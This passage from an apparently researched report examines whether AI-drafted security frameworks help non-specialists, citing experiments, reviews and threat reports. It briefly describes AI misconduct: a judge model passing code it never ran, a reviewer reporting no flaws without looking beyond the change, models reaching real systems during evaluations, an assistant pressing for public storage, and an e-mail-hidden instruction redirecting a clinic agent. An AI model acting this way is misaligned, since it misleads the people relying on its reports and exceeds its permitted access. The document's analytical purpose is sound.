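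The number of working applications fell from 26 to 21 out of 28, and the share of Python tasks that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. As a result, the number of applications that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18, and the share of Python tasks rose only from 20.3% to 30.5%. Neither increase was statistically significant.

Some of that loss came from how the tests were written. The applications written with requirements failed six functional checks that the others had passed, and in four cases the code was just stricter than the test allowed. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test tried to register with "pass1". Another refused to start with an 11-character secret key. A clinic would probably want both restrictions. The other two failures were ordinary programming errors, including a check that rejected every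 valid input.

Farinha wrote the manual, ran the experiment and decided alone why each test had failed. No outside expert has reviewed the manual's content. The security gain on the Python tasks is large enough that it is probably real, but someone else needs to check the account of the lost functions.

### The same experiment with chip designs

Chip designers have more reason to worry about this problem, because nobody can patch a flaw in a chip's circuits after the chip is made. In *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write 98 designs from real open-source chips, each in four hardware languages. A typical flaw left a secret key in a part of the chip that another program would use next.

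They also counted 283 security measures in OpenTitan, an open-source chip project. All of them were recorded in configuration files, which are separate from the description of what the chip does. AI models usually receive only that description, so they may miss these measures.

The researchers then varied what the models received. These are averages across the five models:

| What the model received | Works | Secure | Both |
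|---|---|---|---|
| The functional description only | 76.3% | 23.3% | 19.0% |
| An instruction to write its own security analysis first | 63.4% | 54.2% | 45.6% |
| The name and description of the relevant weakness | 60.1% | 59.4% | 50.2% |
| A working draft to revise against specific requirements | 71.9% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Telling the models to analyse security before writing code more than doubled the share of designs that were both working and secure. Naming the actual weakness added less than five percentage points. This is encouraging for non-specialists, because a security analysis by the same AI is much like the threat model an assistant would draft for them. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and the instruction may have prompted thinking that the models would otherwise do on their own.

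As in Farinha's experiments, fewer designs worked when security was added. The share that worked fell by about 13 points when the models wrote their own analysis first, and by about 16 when they were given the weakness. It fell by only about four points with the method that had the best results, in which the model wrote a working draft first. A program then compared the functional description with a catalogue of known weaknesses and identified the exact parts that needed protection, such as a key that the design never erased. The model made local changes to the draft instead of writing everything with security in mind from the start.

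These designs were each one small component, so they don't show that security can wait until a whole system is finished. Anderson's panel had good reasons to think that adding it that late rarely works. The method does suggest a sensible routine for a beginner with a coding agent, who could get one feature working and then have the agent revise it against the requirements before starting the next.

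### The framework as instructions

These experiments suggest that a framework written in an afternoon may be most useful as instructions to the AI that builds the system. Even a document that nobody at the clinic would have read can change what the agent writes. The threat model also supplies decisions about who may see what, which the agents lacked in the LocalAI task.

There appears to be no study in which agents built a system from a framework drafted by a non-specialist. Farinha's requirements came from a professional's manual, and Yang and colleagues built their catalogue from MITRE's published definitions of hardware weaknesses. So the benefit for a beginner depends first on whether the framework contains the right requirements.

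For one of Farinha's applications, the tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that take a computer an enormous time to process. An attacker can submit such a pattern to tie up the server. The version built from those requirements was vulnerable to this attack, as was the version built without any requirements, but the version whose prompt named the weakness withstood it. The list that the Norwegian experts rated so highly had a similar gap, with no requirement on availability.

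Incorrect instructions may do more damage than missing ones. The evidence comes from patches, which are software changes that fix known flaws. Patching should be easier than designing a defence, since someone has already found the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password manager company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six recently discovered flaws in programs such as Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They chose flaws with complicated official fixes and varied the information they gave the models.

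TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* reports that 26% of the 6,080 AI-generated patches closed the flaw cleanly. Another 49.3% left at least one way to exploit it, and 20.1% closed it but changed how the program behaved. The success rate rose to 65% with correct guidance on how to fix the flaw and fell to 15.2% with incorrect guidance.

The 26% figure has drawn a lot of criticism. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits. The reviewers found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing. They also found that 86% of the patches they examined blocked the supplied attack, but acknowledged that blocking one attack is not a full repair. Trail of Bits has an interest here because it was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme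 that the 1Password report criticises.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, on the other hand, objects that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that by the report's own admission this grading missed most of the defects it was meant to catch. If so, the true share of clean patches could be even lower than 26%. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, also criticizes the report for arithmetic errors and for ignoring earlier research.

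PatchBench, which tests a wider range of flaws in C and C++ programs, gives a better estimate of how often AI patches work. It checks whether each patch removes the flaw itself and leaves the program working. Wheeler reports that AI agents succeeded about half the time. The best agent solved 59% of the tasks, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

I would still take the effect of guidance seriously, though.

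The misleading prompts make the overall average hard to interpret, but they also allow a comparison between good and bad advice. The same flawed grading applied to both, so grading errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 65% and 15.2%. People who repair software for a living might notice that the advice was wrong, but a beginner probably won't notice a bad instruction in their own framework, and the agent may well follow it.

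### Confirming that the requirements were met

Even with the right requirements, somebody has to check whether the code meets them. In Farinha's web applications, Claude marked the code with comments naming the requirements it was supposed to meet, 468 times across 27 of the 28 applications. For a group of requirements that a text search could check, the matching safeguard was present in the same file 95% of the time, but the search could not show whether the safeguards worked.

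A second AI may also approve code too readily. On the Python tasks, the AI judge passed two programs on every security test even though they had not run properly, apparently from reading the code alone. In two of its 371 verdicts on code written with requirements, it justified a pass by citing a requirement named in a comment. A non-specialist who asks another chatbot whether requirement 12 has been met could get the same kind of answer.

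Using a different model as the reviewer could still help. Wu and colleagues tested six agents on 450 tasks. The best agent wrote working and secure code for 113 of them, while at least one agent did so for 198. No agent succeeded on the other 252, so a reviewer from the same group might well miss those flaws too.

Some requirements are simple enough for the owner to test. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, asked several AI models to turn password rules written in plain English into a settings file for Linux. For one set of rules, a model from Cohere left out equals signs in three of its five files, writing "minlen 8" instead of "minlen=8". Linux would have ignored the policy and used its default rules.

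The owner of that system would have a sensible policy and a settings file that looks right, but no protection beyond the defaults. These were older models, and current ones probably make this mistake less often. The owner could have caught the mistake in a minute by trying to set a password that the policy forbids.

The test has to be one that the default settings would fail. Another model in the study, Bloom, produced only blank files and still scored well for accuracy, because several of the policies required little beyond what Linux does by default.

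The clinic manager can test the rule about appointments in much the same way, by logging in as one patient and trying to open another's booking. This won't catch every mistake, but it takes no training. Testing whether a malicious file could harm the system is much harder, because the manager would need to know what such a file looks like.

Thoughtworks' experience with its marketing team's video tool suggests how much an untrained person can catch by asking questions. In one of the two incidents that stopped work, the AI recommended making the tool's file storage public. When the engineers objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. A marketing employee could have raised the same objection but might have accepted the AI's reply.

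In the other incident, an account that the software used had permission to create access passes for databases and other resources far beyond what the job needed. The engineers noticed this before running the code. The permission is called "Access Token Creator", which would mean little to most beginners.

The engineers responded by writing their security rules into a file that the AI reads at the start of every session, which is close to using a framework as instructions. *The VibeSec Reckoning* explains that an AI can misread or ignore a rule, and that a user may talk it out of one. So the engineers also added automatic checks that block the software from going live if they find exposed passwords, excessive permissions or unsafe code.

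The team then released the tool to 150 people during a company hackathon, far fewer than the 10,000 employees it was meant for. They don't report having anyone attack the finished version, so its security is still unproven. A clinic manager could produce a similar rules file in an afternoon with an AI assistant. The automatic checks would be harder, because somebody has to choose them, set them up and interpret the results.

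## What it costs to check a design and keep it working

An AI assistant can draft a security framework for a few dollars, but someone then has to check whether the draft is sound. If experts still do that work and most of the cheap drafts are bad, a sound design can cost more than it did before AI.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a draft costs *d*, a review costs *r*, and a share *p* of drafts is sound. An owner who orders drafts until one passes review will need 1/*p* drafts on average, which is two if half are sound and ten if a tenth are. Ordering and reviewing each draft costs *d* + *r*, so one sound design costs (*d* + *r*)/*p* on average. The figures in this table are invented.

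| Situation | Draft | Review | Share sound | Cost of one sound design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 60,000 |
| Cheap, weaker drafts | 200 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 102,000 |
| Cheap drafts and cheap review | 200 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 12,000 |

If AI drafts are cheaper but weaker and review costs the same, a sound design costs 70% more than before, because an expert has to read ten drafts instead of two. This result depends heavily on the share of drafts that are sound. If it were above 17%, a sound design would cost less than before, and if AI drafts were as good as human ones, it would cost only 20,400. This share appears not to have been measured for either AI or human drafts, so the model can't predict what a real design costs.

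In the model, the owner also throws away every draft that fails. In practice, a reviewer who finds a fault usually says what it is, and an AI assistant can revise the draft for almost nothing. If three rounds of review and repair were enough, the total would be 30,600, about half the old price. But repairs can fail. Schneier's firm broke its client's home-made cipher again after each of the first two repairs, and one of the repairs to Brooks's framework introduced a new fault.

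A more dangerous assumption is that reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose a reviewer approves every sound draft but also one in five unsound ones. When half of all drafts are sound, 83% of the approved designs are sound. When only a tenth of drafts are sound, that falls to 36% with the same reviewer. The owner may not notice, because approved designs would look like a bargain at about 4,300 each, assuming the cheap review price.

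### The attack on HAWK

The best evidence that expert review is getting cheaper comes from cryptography. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website comes from its supposed source. It survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.

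HAWK relies on a mathematical problem that its designers believed to be hard. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find until the model found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

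The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme.

The researcher who ran the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that the attack combines well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. This suggests that human experts could have found it with more time, and an AI model can work for many hours at little cost.

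However, the $100,000 was the cost of a successful search. Anthropic published the strongest attacks it had found, so searches probably cost more per flaw on average. A search that found nothing could have cost as much and left HAWK's security unknown, as Anderson's panel said of failed break-ins.

AI models can break weaker designs more reliably. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes (The Hacker News, 2026). Someone with a home-made cipher, like Schneier's client, could now ask an AI to attack it before paying an expert.

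The HAWK attack was also easy to check, because the researchers could run it against a weakened version of HAWK and see it recover the key. The model also developed a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack was much harder to check, because running it would still take far too much computing. The model developed it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

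Green has had a similar experience with AI models, and finds them much better at producing misleading results that look real than at producing real ones. An AI reviewer's findings therefore need checking, which takes little work when one comes with a working attack. Most criticism of a clinic's threat model, though, would come as an argument that somebody has to assess.

### What AI reviewers still miss

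*CESBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can justify their security verdicts. It gave 11 models 67 claims about protecting cryptographic devices and asked whether each was true, and why. One false claim was that a device can resist a "cold boot" attack just by wiping a key from memory immediately after use. A thief can cut the power before the wipe, and memory chips keep their contents for a while without power, especially when chilled.

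The models judged 88.5% of the claims correctly, but their explanations for those correct verdicts scored only 53.4%. Just 6% of the explanations covered all four points the experts wanted. DeepSeek-V3 judged the most claims correctly, at 97%, but gave some of the worst explanations. A beginner who gets a correct verdict with an incomplete explanation may still not know how to fix the design.

The models erred mostly on the side of caution, rejecting about a quarter of the true claims but accepting only about 3% of the false ones. Suppose an AI reviewer made errors at those rates on whole designs, each review was at the cheap price, and a tenth of drafts were sound. A sound design would then cost 16,000 instead of 12,000, and about a quarter of the approved designs would still be unsound. The real figures could be worse, since a whole design contains many claims. However, Zhou and colleagues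 tested no Claude models, and another AI marked the explanations, although its marks agreed fairly well with a human's.

Reviewers also have to find flaws that nobody has pointed out to them. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested this at Airbnb, using flaws the company had already confirmed and fixed. In one test, an AI agent reviewed the code change that introduced a flaw. In the other, it searched the code as it stood just before the fix.

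| Model | Found when reviewing the change (40 flaws) | Found when searching existing code (49 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 36.7% |

On 12 of the 40 code changes, Opus 4.7 reported no problems without opening any file beyond the change itself. An owner who saw only the empty report couldn't tell how little the model had checked. Airbnb's instructions may partly explain the low scores, because they told the agents to leave out doubtful findings when reviewing changes.

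All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- mistakes in business rules, and ways to exhaust a system's resources
- known flaws in outside components
- the exposure of data fields that only insiders should see
- attacks whose input passes through several services before it does any harm

The exposed data fields matter most for a clinic. Like the coding agents in the LocalAI task, an AI reviewer can't tell from the code who is allowed to see which data. If the owner doesn't explain this to either the AI that builds the system or the one that reviews it, both are likely to miss the same flaw.

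These results come from one company and a small number of flaws, and each test ran only once. GPT-5.5 also judged all the findings, including its own. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms, so an agent with a higher score wouldn't necessarily save a security team more time.

AI does better at comparing documents with a checklist. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) describes a tool that compares an organisation's written policies with 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of safeguards. The tool rates each control as fully covered, partly covered or not covered. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, its ratings matched those of experts on 91% of the controls for one organisation and 85% for another. A full run took just over four hours and cost $84.60.

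The tool's accuracy depended heavily on how it worked. It first found the relevant passages, then checked whether they were complete, then listed what was missing. When the researchers instead gave the same model the policies and a control and simply asked for a verdict, roughly as a beginner with a chat window would, it was right only 55% and 52% of the time.

The tool's most worrying mistakes gave false assurance. A policy might require regular reviews of who has access to a system without saying who carries them out or how often. If the tool marks that control as fully covered, nobody will fill the gap. Even a correct result applies only to the documents, since Saha and Shukla did not check whether anyone followed the policies.

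The cheap review in the cost model is therefore already realistic for comparing a policy with a checklist, but less so for finding out whether a design would withstand an attack. The HAWK attack cost about 1,200 times as much as one run of the policy tool, and the Airbnb agents missed many flaws that people had already found.

### What a machine-checked proof can settle

A program such as Lean can check some claims about a design almost without error. To produce a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI writes the claim and every step of the argument for it in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the ones before. It rejects any proof with a gap, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

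Somebody still has to check that the claim being proved is the right one. Green suggests on Cryptography Engineering that Lean proofs could help verify results like the AES attack, but warns that they depend heavily on the theorem's wording, which often takes an expert to check. For example, a clinic might have a proof that its appointments page never shows one patient another's booking. If the claim doesn't cover the export function, the proof can be valid while the export leaks every booking.

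A proof also relies on its assumptions. Even if someone had proved that breaking HAWK is as hard as solving the mathematical problem behind it, the attack would not have contradicted that proof, because it showed that the problem was easier than HAWK's designers had believed.

Proofs work best for small parts with precise jobs, such as a reference monitor. They are little help in deciding who should hold the keys to the clinic. A proof that the farmer's gate always applied its rules correctly would not have stopped OpenClaw from bypassing it.

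### An expert design with a hundred contributors

Designs for the most demanding systems take a lot of expert time, and little of it is spent writing the text. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described a group of about 40 people from across the industry working on Security Level 5 (SL5), which is meant to withstand a country's best hackers when stealing or sabotaging a company's AI models is their top priority.

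The group has since grown to a core team with about 100 technical contributors, including security engineers from AI companies and government specialists. After nine months of workshops and research, it published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

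Under the draft, AI companies would keep their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. They would also physically limit how fast data can leave the most protected part, so that a thief who defeated every other safeguard still couldn't take a whole model.

An AI assistant could have produced much of the document quickly. The document is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue Saha and Shukla also used, and it copies NIST's original wording for each control. The harder work was deciding what to add and whether AI companies could operate under the additions. Thiergart and colleagues leave open, for example, whether the limit on data leaving the protected area would make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

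An AI could suggest answers to both questions in minutes, but the right ones depend on what chip makers, data centre operators and governments can do and will agree to. The draft also concentrates on measures that take years to put in place, such as special buildings and new security features in AI chips, and faster writing does little to shorten that time. SL5 is an extreme case, and a clinic needs far fewer people to agree.

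### When reviewers have too much to read

In the cost model, the price of a review is fixed. But if experts can't keep up with AI output, as SRLabs warns, reviews will probably become slower, more expensive or less careful. There appear to be no figures on this for security designs, though academic conferences already have a similar problem.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two years before 2027. For 2027, the organisers limited each author to five papers, but STOC's public list still contains 1,665. AI may not be the only reason for the increase, but the selection committee now has about twice as many papers to read.

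Authors must now put their names on their submissions, let the organisers publish the submissions, and record a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The video shifts some of the work of checking from reviewers to authors. Making it takes little effort for someone who understands the paper and a great deal for someone who doesn't. Before reading a clinic's framework, an expert reviewer could similarly ask the manager to explain the reason for each safeguard. The garlic farmer, who could explain why the gate's engine ran as a separate process, might have done reasonably well.

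But a design can be explained well and still be unsound, and a test like this would also reject sound designs whose owners can't explain them. The machine learning conference ICLR faces a similar trade-off when it limits submissions from groups of authors that don't supply a reviewer. Last year, it rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review and accepted the others at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, though many papers from groups without a reviewer were excellent.

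### Running costs

A framework that passes review still has to be run. Suppose this costs 8,000 a year for five years, another invented figure. Before AI, the design and five years of running it would have cost 100,000 in total. With cheap drafts and cheap, reliable review, the total would be 52,000, which is only 48% less even though the design costs 80% less. The longer the framework stays in use, the smaller the saving becomes as a share of the total, unless AI also makes the framework cheaper to run.

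Keeping a design working includes checking it again. HAWK became easier to break because researchers had a better tool, so a review can go out of date even if nobody changes the design.

Using Saha and Shukla's policy tool to recheck documents four times a year would cost only about $340, but somebody has to act on the results. In one of the two organisations, the experts judged that the policies covered 897 of the 1,007 controls only partly or not at all. Spending five minutes on each of those controls would take about 75 hours, not counting the time to rewrite any policies. The experts also found the tool's recommendations less useful than its lists of gaps, giving the recommendations average scores of 3.7 and 3.5 out of 5 for the two organisations. The right fix often depends on information that isn't in the documents, such as who is available to do the work.

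A clinic would need far fewer controls, but someone would still have to close accounts when staff leave, read security alerts and test the backups.

At the other extreme, the SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present at all times in its most protected areas. Staffing one such area around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or more than eight full-time jobs. Companies would also have to vet and continuously monitor those people, and have humans review suspicious incoming data. AI could probably do some of the monitoring. Replacing one of the two people with an AI would be harder to justify, because the draft treats AI models as possible insider threats.

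Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. Saha and Shukla say the human reviewer remains responsible for an audit finding. STOC's call for papers allows reviewers to use AI but holds them responsible for their reviews, and it requires every listed author to be human. The SL5 draft requires a chief security officer or site manager to approve each facility.

In a small clinic, that person is probably the manager who asked the AI assistant for the framework. If only AI checked the framework, the manager would have nobody to share the responsibility with after a breach. Haleliuk describes the same problem with home-made safeguards.

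## Whether cheaper design helps defenders or attackers more

A threat model for a clinic's booking system lists the ways someone could steal patient records. The manager can use it to decide what to repair, but a thief can also use it to plan an attack. Because of this dual use, making design easier with AI raises two worries: that whoever can design a defence can also find its gaps, and that criminals can use an AI assistant to plan and protect their own operations.

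The evidence for the first part is good, but the second part is harder to test. Attackers seem to be getting results from AI faster than defenders are, mostly against owners who never adopted defences that have been public for years.

### Two attackers who used AI

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. At several organisations, they then stole complete sets of log-in details. The attackers apparently wanted money and had low to medium skill. They used at least two commercial AI services at every stage. Amazon believes an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

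The attackers had much less success against well-defended targets. Their notes record repeated failures, often because the owner had installed the latest security updates, and they usually moved on to easier targets. The AI's instructions were accurate, but the attackers couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. RAND's novices had similar trouble carrying out a chatbot's suggestions.

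Amazon can't know how many devices the same people would have reached without AI, so the size of AI's contribution is an expert's guess. The case for better defences is also complicated because these attackers move on to other targets. A clinic with decent safeguards gets protection from them, but some of the harm falls on the next clinic instead. Adding up each owner's gains would therefore overstate the overall benefit.

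A skilled attacker can get more out of AI. Check Point Research (2026) concludes in *VoidLink* that one developer with an AI assistant probably built an advanced piece of malware. The project's planning documents, also largely written by AI, set out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams. About a week after the earliest document, the malware worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The developer had started from a small existing program, and line counts are a poor measure of quality. Still, the malware at first looked to Check Point's researchers like a larger effort by an advanced group.

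VoidLink does not show that beginners can now write advanced malware. In a later digest, Check Point Research (2026) says VoidLink's developer had deep security knowledge and describes most of the AI use it sees on criminal forums as relatively unsophisticated. The nearest equivalent among defenders is Brooks, the NVIDIA engineer, who also used AI to build a working system very quickly and knew enough to direct it.

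### How well criminals protect themselves

AI could also help criminals protect their own operations, but in both cases the attackers protected theirs poorly. The attackers Amazon described kept their plans, stolen passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. The VoidLink developer left source code and planning documents in an open folder. An AI assistant would probably have advised against both if asked. Criminals may neglect basic precautions for the same reasons that small businesses do.

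However, investigators usually see inside an operation only when its owner makes a mistake. Check Point's researchers also make this point, and wonder how many similar projects left no trace. Criminals who asked an AI how to protect their files, and followed the advice, would mostly be missing from the evidence. The two cases show that having an AI assistant doesn't make a criminal careful, but we can't learn from them how many careful criminals there are.

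It would be hard to deny criminals this kind of help, because the advice on encrypting records or restricting access to a folder is the same whether the files belong to a clinic or a thief. If an assistant refused to give it, many clinics would go without help, while the few thieves who asked would only be inconvenienced.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC considers these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without AI tools. But it said that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now. Much of the software behind them began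 as a tool for testing defences, a clear example of dual use.

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies had given similar advice in June. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), they tell leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with unsupported systems, restrict access and prepare for breaches. They say these actions are "not new, but are now urgent".

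An AI assistant could turn that advice into a plan for a clinic in a morning, but replacing an old appointments server takes money and probably a day without appointments. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses. For ordinary systems, adopting known defences is probably harder than designing new ones, so easier design helps defenders less than it first appears to. It does help with translating advice like "restrict access" into particular accounts and dates, which is one part of adoption, and DSIT's survey found that British businesses more often lacked plans than tools.

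Faster attacks matter even when the weaknesses are old, because many owners were safe only as long as nobody looked for those weaknesses. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, a kind of password for programs. It might once have gone unnoticed for years, but attackers can now find it in minutes.

To see how this changes the value of a framework, suppose a clinic has 20 weaknesses and attackers have a 2% chance of finding and using each one in a given year. If those chances are independent, the risk of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A framework that closes 18 of the 20 weaknesses cuts the risk to 4%. If AI raises the chance for each weakness to 20%, the risk is 99% without the framework and 36% (1 − 0.8²) with it.

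In this example, the clinic is slightly less safe with the framework than it was before AI, when it had none. Its manager might decide that the work was wasted, although doing nothing would have been far worse. The two weaknesses the framework missed also matter much more than they used to. This is a problem for beginners especially, because they have the most trouble noticing what an AI draft leaves out.

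### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers for now, even though defenders have it too. Part of his reasoning, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, is that an AI agent gets a clear signal when an attack succeeds but often doesn't when a defence does. The same point came up in RAND's second test.

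Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker may lose almost nothing when an attack fails, but defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a bad update or firewall rule can shut down a business just as an attack could. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down.

That argument applies mainly to AI that changes live systems. Drafting a threat model is one of the safer ways to use AI in defence because the draft can't break anything until somebody acts on it, though it can't stop an attacker until then either.

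When Chismon wrote this in September, software makers had been issuing security updates at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks. Defenders may have had a head start, but it seems to have been short.

The UK's AI Security Institute is more hopeful about the longer term. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute describes its work with the NCSC on using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate responses. It argues that organisations can prepare now in ways that will help defenders keep an advantage as AI improves.

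### Where known defences run out

Designers can follow established practice only where it exists, and much of it has yet to be established for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists some of the difficulties. Agents may have far too much access to data and tools, they behave unpredictably, and they can act faster than humans can review.

Ordinary access controls handle only some of this. Suppose a clinic lets an agent read incoming e-mail and change appointments. A permission check can stop the agent from opening medical records. But because the agent is allowed to change appointments, the check would let it cancel Tuesday's whether the request came from the manager or from an instruction hidden in an e-mail.

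Companies that build these agents also have trouble with them. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, so familiar precautions would probably have protected many of those systems. Keeping an agent within the limits of a test is a newer problem, similar to the one the garlic farmer was trying to solve.

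An AI assistant has fewer tested examples to draw on when helping to secure an AI agent than a booking system, so a beginner's framework for an agent deserves more suspicion. It might also be more useful if it works, because the professional alternatives are so new.

Known defences may also become less adequate for ordinary systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute has built, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on 1 December, a week after saying that attackers were using nothing new. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a test and the other real attacks, but the earlier one may not be reassuring for long.

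Even so, the NCSC's advice after the test was to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours, which is the old advice with a much shorter deadline. A clinic whose computer technician visits once a month can't meet that deadline, however good its framework is.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and publishing a design

Defenders should not rely on keeping a design secret, even if attackers can use security knowledge too. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born cryptographer, warned against this in 1883, when he argued that military ciphers should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about them except the key. Many people have to know how a system works, and any of them may talk. The owner can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole design can take years. For the same reasons, a sound framework must withstand an attacker who knows its design.

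Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish everything. A clinic loses little by revealing that staff need a code from their phones to log in. Its complete threat model is more sensitive, because it may list an old laptop that nobody has fixed and the risks the manager has chosen to accept. Such details are easier to exploit now that an unskilled attacker can ask an AI to interpret them. The attackers Amazon reported on did this with a description of one victim's internal network.

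Publishing the general design can attract reviewers, as it did for HAWK, whose weakness was found before anyone had deployed it. The SL5 group published its draft even though the draft assumes extremely capable attackers. But publication helps only if competent people read the design, and the farmer's request for criticism of PipeOS shows no replies.

An attacker may be able to work out part of an AI-drafted framework without seeing it. They could ask the same assistant to protect a similar clinic and get much the same plan, perhaps with the same omissions. Yu and colleagues saw a related pattern among penetration testers, who tended to follow similar paths when they used the same AI. It is unknown whether attackers could benefit from this, but it gives the manager another reason to add facts about the clinic that an AI wouldn't guess.

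Secrecy probably matters more to attackers than to defenders. A well-designed log-in system can stay secure after its design is published, but malware becomes less useful once security firms can recognise it. Publishing what investigators learn about attackers' tools may therefore help defenders more than publishing defensive designs helps attackers.

### Limits on the strongest models

Drafting a security framework doesn't require the most powerful AI models, and ordinary ones already help many defenders do it. AI developers mainly restrict help with finding and exploiting flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, but security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes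 Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organisations must apply for Mythos. OpenAI also gives verified defenders additional access, and has recommended its general GPT-5.5 model with this access for most defensive teams.

The case for these limits is that the same models can help both attackers and defenders. Amazon's attackers got stuck when standard approaches failed, and a more capable model might have got them past that point. Giving defenders access first lets them fix flaws before attackers can find those flaws as easily. Anthropic did this with Mythos by giving early access to organisations that secure critical software.

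The main objection is that attackers can find similar help elsewhere. This became a public dispute in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by withdrawing both models from all customers. Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* that 54 security professionals signed a letter of protest. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could already find insecure code just as well, and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous.

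One signatory, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable. He found no risks in it that other public models didn't also pose, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the same time, but said such a process should not become the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

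The protest is weaker evidence against the limits that developers set themselves. Its signatories objected to a government order that had cut off everyone's access to a model with safeguards, and they acknowledged Anthropic's efforts to prevent attackers from misusing it. Some of them work for security vendors, which have a commercial interest in access. Anthropic sells the models it restricts, so its account isn't neutral either.

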